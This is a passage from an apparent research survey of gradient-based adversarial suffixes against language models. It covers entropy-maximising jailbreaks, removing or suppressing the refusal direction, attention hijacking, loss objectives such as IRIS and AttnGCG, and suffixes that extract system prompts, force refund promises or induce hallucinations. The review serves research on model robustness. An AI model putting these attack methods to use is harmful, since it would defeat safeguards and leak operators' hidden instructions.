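Suppose that, in the four-token example, the 97% token begins a refusal and the other three begin something else. The search cannot raise the entropy much without taking probability from the refusal. If the probabilities become 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the chance of avoiding the refusal token rises from 3% to 60%. Once the model has begun some other way, it tends to continue that way, as it does after a prefilled opening. If one in six of the answers that begin some other way is harmful, the chance that any given answer is harmful rises from 0.5% to 10%, and the chance of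 at least one harmful answer in fifty rises from 22% to over 99%.

This explanation assumes that the first token largely determines whether the model refuses. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) makes the same assumption in its own suffix search. It estimates the chance of refusal from the probability that the first token is one of a fixed set of refusal openings, because sampling a full answer for every candidate would take too much compute.

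Answering must also be a realistic alternative to refusing before the attack. In *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in models that accept both images and text. Refusals concentrated at tokens where the model was already uncertain and gave substantial probability to tokens that did not lead to refusal. Their attack maximises entropy by changing an image, again with no target phrase.

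None of this follows from the mathematics of entropy, which doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. A suffix could split the probability evenly among "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "As", and the model would still refuse every time. It could also spread the probability over openings that lead to nonsense. Whether the output is harmful depends on how the model would continue after each opening.

The circuit-breaker results fit this account, since avoiding a refusal is not enough if a defence also disrupts harmful text after it has begun. Maximising entropy reached only 7% on the circuit-breaker model with fifty answers, although the affirmative phrase did little better at 11%. For the deeply aligned Llama 2, the researchers conjecture that training covered recovery from only one class of affirmative openings, and so did not cover the wider range that entropy produces. This can only be part of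 the reason, because the affirmative phrase worked nearly as well there.

Maximising entropy in other settings gives quite different results. *Retracing the Past* (2025) optimises a snippet of text to make the model uncertain about each next token in it, and finds that the model then emits memorised training data. *Chatter Attack* (2026) raises the entropy of generated tokens to keep a reasoning model uncertain, so that it uses more computation. The results differ because the objective sets only the level of uncertainty, while the output depends on the prompt and the model.

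Maximising entropy can produce unsafe output even when the request is harmless, which complicates the claim that the harm comes from the request. In *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models*, He, Tian and colleagues (2025) made tiny changes to ordinary photographs and asked three models for captions. The changes were designed to raise entropy only at the 20% of token positions where the model was already least certain. A safety judge labelled between 20% and 31% of the resulting captions as unsafe. In one caption, a person holding a spoon became a person with a rope around the neck.

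The rate of harmful content fell when the researchers kept the altered caption's opening words but restored the original photograph. Some harmful content remained even with no image, so part of the effect came from the words the model had already written. Uncertainty can therefore produce disturbing content by itself, at least in captions. However, most of the wrong captions were harmless, and a caption that wrongly describes violence is very different from working instructions for a crime. The Munich experiments used only harmful requests, so they can't measure how often an entropy suffix would make answers to innocent questions unsafe.

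It is also unclear whether higher entropy itself helps the attack or only the drop in refusals does. Ordinary jailbreaks offer weak evidence that entropy and attack success are linked. In *Furina* (2026), suffixes from the AmpleGCG generator raised the attack success rate from 8% to 24%, while token entropy rose only from 0.289 to 0.306. A rise that small could easily be a by-product of the model refusing less often. A better test would compare maximising entropy with an objective that only lowers the probability of refusal openings, using the same prompts and number of samples.

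### How far the result reaches

Judging fifty answers gives the judge fifty chances to make a mistake. Two people checked 400 answers that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. They agreed with it on 59% of the single greedy answers, and on 54% of the sampled answers that were the only one flagged for their prompt. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's ASR@50 on Llama 3.1 only from 65% to 62%, because most successful prompts had several flagged answers, and at least one was probably harmful. This reasoning is weaker if the judge repeatedly misjudges the same kind of answer. The correction also covers only the usual objectives, and maximising entropy leaves more answers just below the threshold.

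The entropy experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers also tested sampling on Llama 3.1 70B, but with two other attacks, so those results are not evidence about maximising entropy on a larger model. The researchers call the entropy objective a proof of concept. Applying it to more than the first token brought no improvement and sometimes made the answers incoherent. The first token may also be the wrong one to target in a model that writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to answer.

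The closest extension, *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel*, concerns images. Defenders can use entropy too, as Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) do in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*. Two of the Munich researchers have since worked on an attack that again uses a judge. In *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion language model to write prompts that a judge of harmfulness prefers. Against a circuit-breaker model with an added detector, the kind of defence on which maximising entropy did worst, they report considerably higher success than earlier attacks.

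## How does a suffix act inside the model, and can that effect be optimised directly?

A successful suffix makes a model's activations after a harmful request resemble those after a harmless one, partly by drawing attention away from the request. An attacker can add a term for either effect to the loss. Penalising refusal-related activations raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 2% to 58%, but that attack also optimised for a target text. A similar attack without a target text produced almost no harmful answers.

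### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one direction in activation space that controls whether a model refuses. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the user's text. For a given layer and token position, the refusal direction is a difference of means:

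r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

The subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common, such as the template. Researchers compute directions for traits such as sycophancy in the same way. Each combination of layer and template position gives a candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on further instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal with little other change to the model.

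Two groups of activations can differ along a direction that has no influence on the answer, so the researchers tested the direction by removing it and by adding it. If r̂ is r scaled to length one, removal changes every activation x, at every layer and position, to

x_new = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For the addition test, they added r to the activations at a single layer.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the means are (4, 1) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 0). Removal turns an activation of (5, 2) into (0, 2), and addition turns (1, 3) into (4, 3), so both change only the first number.

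The tests covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removal had few side effects. Most models kept their scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, fell consistently. Preliminary experiments showed no change in the models' personality.

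In one model family, Llama 2, removing the refusal direction did not always work. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt. GCG reached 34.5% with that prompt. Something besides this direction must therefore help keep Llama 2 from answering. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might represent harm or danger.

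### One suffix in a small model

Arditi and colleagues then examined a suffix that worked on many requests to Qwen 1.8B. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions that it normally refused, with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix and with a suffix of random tokens of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

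The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with random tokens. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The comparison with random tokens rules out the possibility that any junk string would have the same effect.

To find the cause, Arditi and colleagues looked at attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a weight, transforms the tokens' vectors and adds them up according to those weights. The researchers picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally gave most of their weight to the harmful instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, they shifted that weight to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply.

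This is a plausible mechanism, but the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model. It also shows only that the attack and the drop in the refusal direction occur together. A direct test would be to restore the direction while leaving the suffix in place, and check whether the model refuses again.

Two other experiments come closer to that test. Arditi and colleagues cite a separate 2023 paper led by Andy Zou, in which amplifying a model's representation of harmfulness made the model refuse more often, even with jailbreaks applied. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) computed a vector from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken other, quite different classes. Different jailbreaks may therefore act on the model in a similar way.

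### Attention hijacking

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* examines many GCG suffixes, some of which work on far more requests than others. It focuses on the last template tokens before the model's answer. At each layer, the attention heads add a vector to each of these tokens. That vector is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so the researchers could compute how much of it came from the request, the suffix or the template. They call each source's share its "dominance".

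Dominance is more informative than attention weight because a token with a large weight can still contribute little if its transformed vector is short or other contributions cancel it.

GCG suffixes dominated the last template tokens unusually strongly, and more universal suffixes generally dominated them more. The researchers call this hijacking. It would help explain universality, because a suffix that displaces the request's influence on these tokens may depend little on what the request is.

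The paper also has causal evidence that the attack depends on the flow of information from the suffix to the template tokens. The researchers tested this by blocking the flow in some runs and by copying activations from one run to another. They also built a defence that dampens the flow while the model is running. It at least halved the attack's success rate, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. These results are much stronger evidence than the correlation with universality, but the attack may also work in other ways, since it kept up to half of its success under the defence.

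### Which suffixes work on new prompts?

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied transfer on a much larger scale. They ran GCG 100 times, with different random seeds, on each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been optimised for, a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

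They measured three quantities at the layer where they had computed the refusal direction. The first is the prompt's alignment with refusal, r̂ · a, where a is the activation without a suffix. If the suffix changes that activation by d, the other two can be written as

push = −(r̂ · d)

orthogonal shift = ‖d − (r̂ · d) r̂‖

The push is how far the suffix moves the activation against the refusal direction. The orthogonal shift is how far it moves the activation at right angles to that direction. In the two-number example, a suffix that moves an activation from (5, 2) to (2, 6) has a push of 3 and an orthogonal shift of 4.

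Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to predict which combinations would succeed. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation, so a coefficient of 0.69 doubles the odds. "Alone" means that the regression used only that quantity, and "together" means that it used all three.

| Quantity | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
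|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Push, together | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, together | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Prompt's alignment, alone | 0.31 | −1.54 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Prompt's alignment, together | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |

The push is the best predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the prompt's alignment with refusal matters more. The Vicuna result may be weak evidence about suffixes, though. Vicuna answers some harmful requests without any suffix, and the regressions include those requests, so alignment may partly identify the prompts that never needed an attack.

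The three quantities and their interactions explain 69% of the variation in success on Qwen, 59% on Llama 2 and 50% on Vicuna, but only 19% on Llama 3.2. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explains less than 5% on every model. A suffix optimised for a request about fraud is therefore not much more likely to work on another request about fraud than on one about weapons.

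The push is less useful as an explanation than these figures suggest. Ball and colleagues measured it by running the model on the new prompt with the suffix attached, just before the model answered. By then, the activation may already reflect whether the model will refuse or comply. A large push would then predict success without causing it.

An experiment that rephrased the prompts gives some causal support. Ball and colleagues had Vicuna rephrase each request in ten ways, then compared the change in its alignment with refusal against the change in attack success rate (ASR). Rephrasings that were less aligned with refusal tended to be easier to attack, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2), and rephrasing changes more about a request than its alignment.

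### The shift orthogonal to refusal

The orthogonal shift matters because it shows that the suffix changes more than refusal. Removing the refusal direction changes an activation only along that direction. A suffix has to work through tokens, each of which affects many aspects of the activation at once, so it also moves the activation in other directions.

On its own, a larger orthogonal shift predicted success on all four models, though barely on Vicuna. When the regression also included the push, the shift's coefficient shrank on Qwen and Llama 3.2 and became negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. This is probably because powerful suffixes move the activation a long way in every direction, so a large orthogonal shift often accompanies a large push. For a given push, a larger orthogonal shift seems to help the attack on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but hurt it on Vicuna and Llama 2.

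The mixed signs are less surprising given that the orthogonal shift measures only the size of a change, not its direction. An activation has thousands of dimensions, and all but one are orthogonal to refusal. Two suffixes could therefore both have an orthogonal shift of 4 but affect the answer differently. One might make the model answer in verse, which could leave the harmful content intact, while the other might make it lose track of the request, which would ruin the answer.

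The measure also can't show that a suffix changes style or persona, because any added text moves the activation somewhat, even a "thank you". To learn what a suffix changes, one would have to compare the shift it causes with known directions or examine the answers. The shift does show that a suffix has a broader effect inside the model than removing the refusal direction does.

### One direction or several?

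Part of what Ball and colleagues count as orthogonal may still concern refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used gradients to search for sets of directions that all control refusal. It found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In a two-dimensional cone, for example, there are two perpendicular directions, b_1 and b_2, and every mixture

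λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2, with λ_1 and λ_2 at least zero

also controls refusal. If r̂ happened to equal b_1, a suffix that suppressed b_2 would have no push at all. All of its effect would count as orthogonal shift.

Refusals also differ by type. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 (an angle of 53 to 66 degrees), and several were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core of features, while other features affect how the model refuses.

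These results are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, because a single direction can be enough to switch refusal on or off in most models without being the only direction that does so. That direction may be a good enough target for an attacker, but it is too narrow for someone trying to work out what a suffix changes.

It is also unclear whether a suffix hides the harm in a request or only stops the model from acting on it. The 2023 paper led by Andy Zou found that suffixes barely changed the model's representation of harmfulness, while Arditi and colleagues found a large drop in the refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while leaving the harmfulness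 direction in place. But *Understanding Jailbreak Success* reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce the representation of harm. The findings may differ partly because the teams read activations at different positions, since the attention evidence suggests that suffixes have much of their effect at the template tokens.

### Penalising the refusal direction

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, began with an oddity in GCG's results. They optimised one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, suffixes worked on the request they were optimised for 34% of the time, but the best suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 2% and 18%.

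Picking the best of fifty suffixes favours lucky ones, especially when the same requests are used to pick and to score them. Repeated runs with different seeds did vary a lot. But lucky picks can't explain why even the average suffix did better on the whole set than suffixes did on the requests they were made for. Zou and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that a suffix made for 25 requests beat suffixes made for one. Huang and colleagues suspected that the best suffixes disable refusal in general instead of forcing one particular opening to the reply.

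Their objective, IRIS, rewards this directly:

L(s) = −(1 − β) log p(y | x, s) + β Σ_h (r̂ · h)²

x is the request, s is the suffix, y is a target text, and h ranges over the last input token's activations at every layer. The first term is the usual target-string loss. The second is zero when none of these activations has a component along the refusal direction, and β sets the balance between the two terms. If the components at three layers are 3, 2 and 1, the sum of their squares is 14. Reducing the first from 3 to 1 lowers the sum by 8, but reducing the last from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1, so the search concentrates on the layers where the refusal component is largest.

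The target text is the answer the model gives when the researchers remove its refusal direction. The modified model resembles the compliant copy that Thompson and Sklar used, but it needs no fine-tuning.

With GCG as the search method, the ASR on Llama 3 8B rose from 2% to 58%. IRIS still reached 50% with the usual "Sure, here is" target, so most of the gain came from the activation term. The best value of β was 0.75. Setting β to 1, which drops the target text, gave worse results. The activation term seems to help most when something else keeps the answer on topic.

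IRIS penalised refusal when optimising its suffixes, but some of them also changed the form of the answer by making Llama 3 respond in a foreign language. The judge often failed to flag these answers as harmful, so the measured ASR may be too low.

Ball and colleagues tried a similar change to the loss on Llama 3.2 1B, with much smaller gains. Rewarding the push raised the share of suffix and prompt combinations that succeeded from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six strengths, and rewarding the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. Too strong a reward lowered the success rate in both cases, and it fell to 0.1% with the orthogonal reward at the highest strength.

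The result for the orthogonal shift is shaky because it rests on 53 successes rather than 29, among 100 suffixes each tried on 20 prompts. One suffix that happened to work on every prompt would account for most of the difference. The gains are hard to compare with those of IRIS because Ball and colleagues averaged each suffix's results over many prompts, while Huang and colleagues tested each suffix on its own request.

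### Optimising activations alone

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* introduces Activation-Guided GCG, which replaces the target-string loss with a loss on activations. It compares five versions on Llama 2 7B. Four of them minimise the squared component along the refusal direction:

- **Single** uses one layer and one token position.
- **Layer** uses one layer and all positions.
- **Token** uses one position and all layers.
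- **All** uses every layer and every position.

The fifth version, **Negative**, uses the same layer and position as Single but minimises the component without squaring it. Its loss therefore keeps falling as the component drops below zero, where a squared loss would rise again.

The researchers optimised one universal suffix for each version, using 200 search steps, and tested it on new requests. They scored the answers with a list of refusal phrases and two judge models, Llama Guard and HarmBench's judge.

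| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful, Llama Guard | Harmful, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The paper emphasises the first column, where the All version's success rate is close to that of removing the direction. But the phrase list counts 39% of answers as successes even without a suffix, and neither judge rated any of those answers harmful. The All version succeeds on 1% of requests by HarmBench's judge, compared with 62% for removing the direction. The suffixes mostly stopped the model from using familiar refusal phrases without making it do what the user asked.

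One possible reason is that the loss includes no target text. Without it, nothing in the loss prevents a suffix from lowering the component along the refusal direction by making the request unintelligible. The search was also short, and ordinary GCG did no better with the same number of steps.

Two versions of this work draw opposite conclusions about where refusal is located. A workshop abstract, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, claims that suppression works better at a single layer and position than everywhere, and infers that refusal is localised. The paper with the table claims the reverse, and infers that refusal is distributed.

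The table's results are inconclusive. The All version scores higher on the phrase list and Llama Guard, while Single scores higher on HarmBench's judge. Each version has only one suffix, so a different random seed could change the order. Even a clear difference would be doubtful evidence of the direction's location, because one loss may be easier to minimise than another. The paper mentions that a broader objective might give the search a more useful gradient. Removing the direction at selected layers and positions would test its location more directly, because the result would not depend on how well GCG can optimise each loss.

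### Rewarding attention to the suffix

Attention can also serve as an objective. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, noticed that the attention Llama 2 gave to the suffix rose during a GCG run, along with the success rate. Attention to the system prompt and the request generally fell. They added a reward for this to the loss:

L(s) = w_t L_target(s) − w_a A(s)

L_target is the usual target-string loss, and A is the average attention weight from the target tokens to the suffix tokens in the model's last layer. The coefficients w_t and w_a set the balance between the two terms. Wang and colleagues kept the target-string loss so that attention to the request would not fall too far, since a model that doesn't attend to the request can't carry it out.

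The tests used seven models, 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The average attack success rate rose from 64.3% to 70.6%. The gains ranged from 1 percentage point on Mistral 7B, where GCG already reached 94%, to 12 points on Gemma 7B. With 100 requests per model, many of the individual gains could be due to chance, but all seven models are unlikely to have improved by chance.

The gain is probably modest because ordinary GCG already redirects attention. In one comparison, the average attention weight on the request fell by 22% with GCG and by 29% with AttnGCG. AttnGCG's objective also depends only on attention weights, which do not show how much information a token contributes, and these are taken from the last layer, after most of the computation has happened.

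*Attention Eclipse* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues) uses a more flexible attention loss that can strengthen or weaken attention between chosen parts of the prompt. It reports an ASR of 91.2% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 67.9% for GCG. Wang and colleagues measured 48% for GCG on the same model, so the two improvements are not directly comparable.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* describes a version of GCG that rewards suffixes for dominating the last template tokens. It aims to increase universality, the share of harmful requests on which a suffix works. The paper reports improvements of up to five times with no extra computation. The largest gain was on Llama 3.1, where universality rose about 4.5 times, from 2.10% to 9.45%, though a typical suffix still failed on about nine requests in ten.

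## Can a suffix be optimised for ends other than harmful answers?

A suffix search can make a model write chosen digits, repeat its hidden instructions or end a conversation, because GCG works with any suitable loss computed from the model. It can also find unreadable prompts that get nearly the same answers as an ordinary instruction. The evidence that a suffix can change a model's traits is weaker. In a 2026 study, suffixes lowered models' scores for sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). But the study measured sycophancy by having models choose between fixed answers, and a suffix can change that choice without changing the trait.

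### Other target texts

*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping et al., 2024) used GCG for many different aims, mostly against Llama 2 7B. The simplest test was to make the model answer with a specific sequence of random digits. Llama 2 had practically no chance of doing this unprompted, but it did so every time with 256 optimised tokens in the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly.

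Their attack that ends a conversation shows how little of the search has to change. A chat model finishes each answer with a special end-of-turn token, e. To make the model write e immediately, whatever the user asked, the loss becomes

L(s) = −(1/N) Σ_j log p(e | x_j, s, c)

where x_1, …, x_N are random user requests, s is the suffix and c is the template text after it. GCG computes gradients, makes shortlists and tests swaps exactly as before.

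If the end-of-turn token e has a probability of 0.1% after each of three requests, the average loss is 6.9. Swap A raises the probability to 50% for a pancake recipe but leaves it unchanged for the other two requests, so the average loss falls to 4.8. Swap B raises the probability to only 5%, but does so for all three requests, and the average loss falls to 3.0. GCG keeps swap B because its loss is lower. The finished suffix had 16 tokens and made Llama 2 end its turn immediately, whatever the request before it.

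| Aim | Target in the loss | Result with Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Write arbitrary digits | One random sequence | The exact sequence every time |
| Promise a refund against instructions | The promise, word for word | The promise every time |
| Reveal the system prompt | The system prompt of each training example | 90.4% overlap on unseen system prompts |
| Write far too much | "Hello There" 24 times | Average length rises from 128 to 6,019 tokens |
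| End the conversation | The end-of-turn token | The model stops at once |

Geiping and colleagues measure success by how much of the target text appears in the answer, averaged over 50 sampled answers, so their percentages cannot be compared with attack success rates (ASRs) on harmful requests.

To find a suffix that makes the model reveal its system prompt, the search needs a different target for each training example. The suffix has to make the model copy the prompt, because a suffix that contained the answer would not work on system prompts outside the training examples. The suffix did this even though the system prompt also told the model never to reveal its instructions.

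The refund attack works differently because the suffix has to supply the content. A suffix of 64 optimised tokens made a car dealer's chatbot promise a refund, though the chatbot had been told never to give one. The successful suffixes contained scrambled pieces of the promise. When the search could use only punctuation and other non-alphabetic tokens, the refund attack's success rate fell from 100% to 9.8%. The copying attack still succeeded 80.2% of the time under the same restriction, probably because the text to copy was already in the prompt.

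In the attack that produced very long answers, the target covered only the beginning of the output, a repeated "Hello There". The model then left the chat format, began to write gibberish and failed to stop. Forced text can also have a much more limited effect. Some suffixes made a model swear, after which it commented on its own language or asked the user to explain. Exact outputs like these, including the word "Hacked" that agent-written searches forced from Meta-SecAlign, are therefore no evidence of a lasting change in how a model answers.

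One failed attack changed the style of the model's refusals. Geiping and colleagues minimised the probability of a list of refusal phrases, hoping that Llama 2 would comply. It still refused, but in mock-Shakespearean English ("Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible"), which satisfied the objective because it made every phrase on the list improbable.

### Hallucinations from a reworded question

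A stray string of symbols is easy to notice, so *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) requires the attacked question to keep its meaning. The systems studied find a relevant passage and have a model answer from it. An "intrinsic hallucination" is an answer that is unfaithful to that passage. The attacker can change only the question.

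One variant of GCG edits the question's own tokens instead of adding a suffix, and its target response to every question is "Unable to answer". At each position, BERT, a model that predicts missing words, proposes replacements that fit the context. A second model discards any version of the question that is too far from the original in meaning, and the gradient ranks the remaining versions.

After the search, a judge model checks that the original and modified questions imply each other. The attack success rate is the share of originally faithful answers that become unfaithful, counting only questions that pass this check.

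The table averages the ASR over five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The last dataset supplies passages that are deliberately false.

| Method | How it changes the question | Finance documents | General topics | False passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Swaps in synonyms | 1.1% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| GCG | Swaps tokens ranked by gradient | 9.8% | 2.7% | 19.1% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites it, with feedback from judges | 15.1% | 16.0% | 31.0% |
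| SECA | A language model rewrites it, and the target's probability selects a version | 31.9% | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| SRA | Adds up to three tokens at the end | 45.4% | 29.9% | 65.2% |

GCG's rate on a single model and dataset ranged from 0% to 27.3%. It generally did better than synonym replacement but worse than methods that had a language model rewrite the question. It probably did worse because it had few swaps to choose from, and a paraphrase often has to change several words at once. GCG's questions were also far less natural than SRA's, with perplexities of 57 to 13,379 compared with 16 to 929.

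SRA, the only one of the five methods that adds a suffix, did best on average. It chooses the suffix tokens using a hallucination judge instead of a target phrase. Sharma and colleagues treat such a short addition as preserving the question's meaning, but caution that SRA is not strictly comparable with the methods that rephrase the question.

Only 6.2% of GCG's successes were hallucinations in the usual sense of containing unsupported or fabricated content. In 39.6%, the model declined to answer, hedged or claimed that it lacked information, which matched the optimisation target. It misread the passage in 20.8% and drew an invalid inference in 18.8%. (An answer could fall into several categories or none.) An unfaithful answer might be factually correct when the passage was deliberately false.

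The hallucination judge seems reasonably reliable. Two people labelled 150 examples, and their agreement with the judge beyond chance was 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on whether two questions meant the same thing was lower, at 0.68 and 0.64, so some of the counted attacks may have changed the question's meaning.

Closed models were also vulnerable, though not to GCG, which needs their weights. A version of SECA that relies only on a judge cut GPT-5 mini's faithful answers to the false passages from 72% to 22%.

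### Matching everything a prompt would produce

The GCG attacks so far all target a specific text. A search can instead try to reproduce the full range of answers that another prompt would produce. Geiping and colleagues tried this on a small scale by searching for nonsense tokens that Llama 2 13B would treat like the name "Sam Altman". When asked for a joke about the nonsense tokens, the model told one about Altman.

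Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, did this for whole instructions. They call the result an evil twin: a prompt that people can't read but that has nearly the same effect as a readable one. If p* is the original prompt and p the candidate, they minimise the KL divergence between the answers the two prompts produce:

D(p*‖p) = average over answers d to p* of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)]

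The first term does not depend on p, so the search can ignore it. With n answers sampled from the original prompt, the loss becomes

L(p) = −Σ_i log P(d_i | p)

This is the target-string loss summed over many targets, all of them the model's own answers. Thompson and Sklar also matched a distribution, but theirs came from a modified copy of the model, while this one comes from the same model with a different prompt.

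Suppose that a sailor prompt makes a model open with "Ahoy" 70% of the time and "Arr" 30% of the time. Candidate A gives 60% and 40%, and candidate B gives 95% and 5%. A search with the single target "Ahoy" would select B. The KL divergence is 0.02 for A and 0.32 for B, so a search with the new objective would select A.

Melamed and colleagues took 100 instructions from a public dataset and sampled 100 answers to each from Vicuna 7B. They also asked GPT-4 to guess each instruction from its answers. When GCG started from arbitrary tokens, its prompt was closer to the original than GPT-4's, as measured by KL divergence, for 54% of instructions. This rose to 92% when GCG started from GPT-4's guess. The comparison favours GCG because GCG directly minimised that divergence, while GPT-4 only wrote a plausible prompt.

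Two prompts can mean much the same to a reader and still produce noticeably different answers. One of the original prompts was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The optimised prompt contained "stars", the misspelling "efect" and several word fragments, and its divergence was 4.4. These figures mean that a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less likely after the optimised prompt than after the original, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question.

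Many of these prompts also worked on other models. Google's Gemini Pro answered the original instruction faithfully for 75 of the 100 prompts, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, as graded by GPT-4. The searches started from readable sentences, and the recognisable words that survived probably helped the prompts transfer.

The same loss could in principle be used to find a suffix that changes a model's manner of speaking. For example, one could sample answers from a model told to talk like a sailor, then search for a suffix that makes those answers likely without the instruction. The twins are not evidence that such a suffix would work on new questions, because Melamed and colleagues optimised each twin for a single instruction.

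### What the unreadable prompts contain

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analysed such prompts token by token. They used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that made Pythia 6.9B, an open model without chat training, write a chosen continuation. They could shorten 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation, and about a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary.

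They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. Half the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, while others had hundreds. Tokens with few substitutes tended to be related in meaning to the continuation, and their substitutes were often near-synonyms, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Replacing the final token almost always changed the continuation, and that token usually led naturally into it.

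This makes the prompts less mysterious, but the sample is 208 successful searches for short continuations. In a chat model, template tokens also separate the user's last token from the answer, though Rakotonirina and colleagues report similar results for one instruction-tuned model.

In a broader study, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) optimised evil twins on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They removed one token at a time and measured the KL divergence between the answers before and after. A single token usually had far more influence than the rest. That token was most often punctuation, though nouns made up the largest share of influential tokens overall. Ordinary prompts showed a similar pattern, but the optimised prompts used more tokens that were rare in the training data, at least for the two models whose training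 text the researchers could check.

A simple classifier could tell optimised prompts from ordinary ones using only a few numbers from the models' activations. The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into next-token probabilities. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions for the two kinds of prompt were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. Very different activations can lead to nearly the same answers, which is another reason not to treat the orthogonal shift measured by Ball and colleagues as a sign that a suffix has changed the model's style or persona.

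### A trait direction as the objective

Suffixes can also be optimised to reduce a trait. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, optimise eight-token suffixes against a trait direction, computed much like the refusal direction. The traits are sycophancy, hallucination and "myopic reward", a preference for short-term gains over better long-term outcomes.

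The first method, RESGA, uses v, the plain difference between the mean activations for examples with the trait and those for examples without it. The activations come from layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and from layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B.

Their second method, SAEGA, builds the direction from the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that describes an activation using a small number of features from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. SAEGA takes the 20 features whose average strength differs most between the two sets of examples and adds up their directions w_i, weighted by that difference:

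v = Σ_i w_i × (mean strength with the trait − mean strength without it)

If one feature averages 5 with the trait and 1 without it, and another averages 0 and 2, their contribution is 4w_1 − 2w_2.

Both methods then look for a suffix s that maximises

f(s) = −(a · v) / ‖a‖

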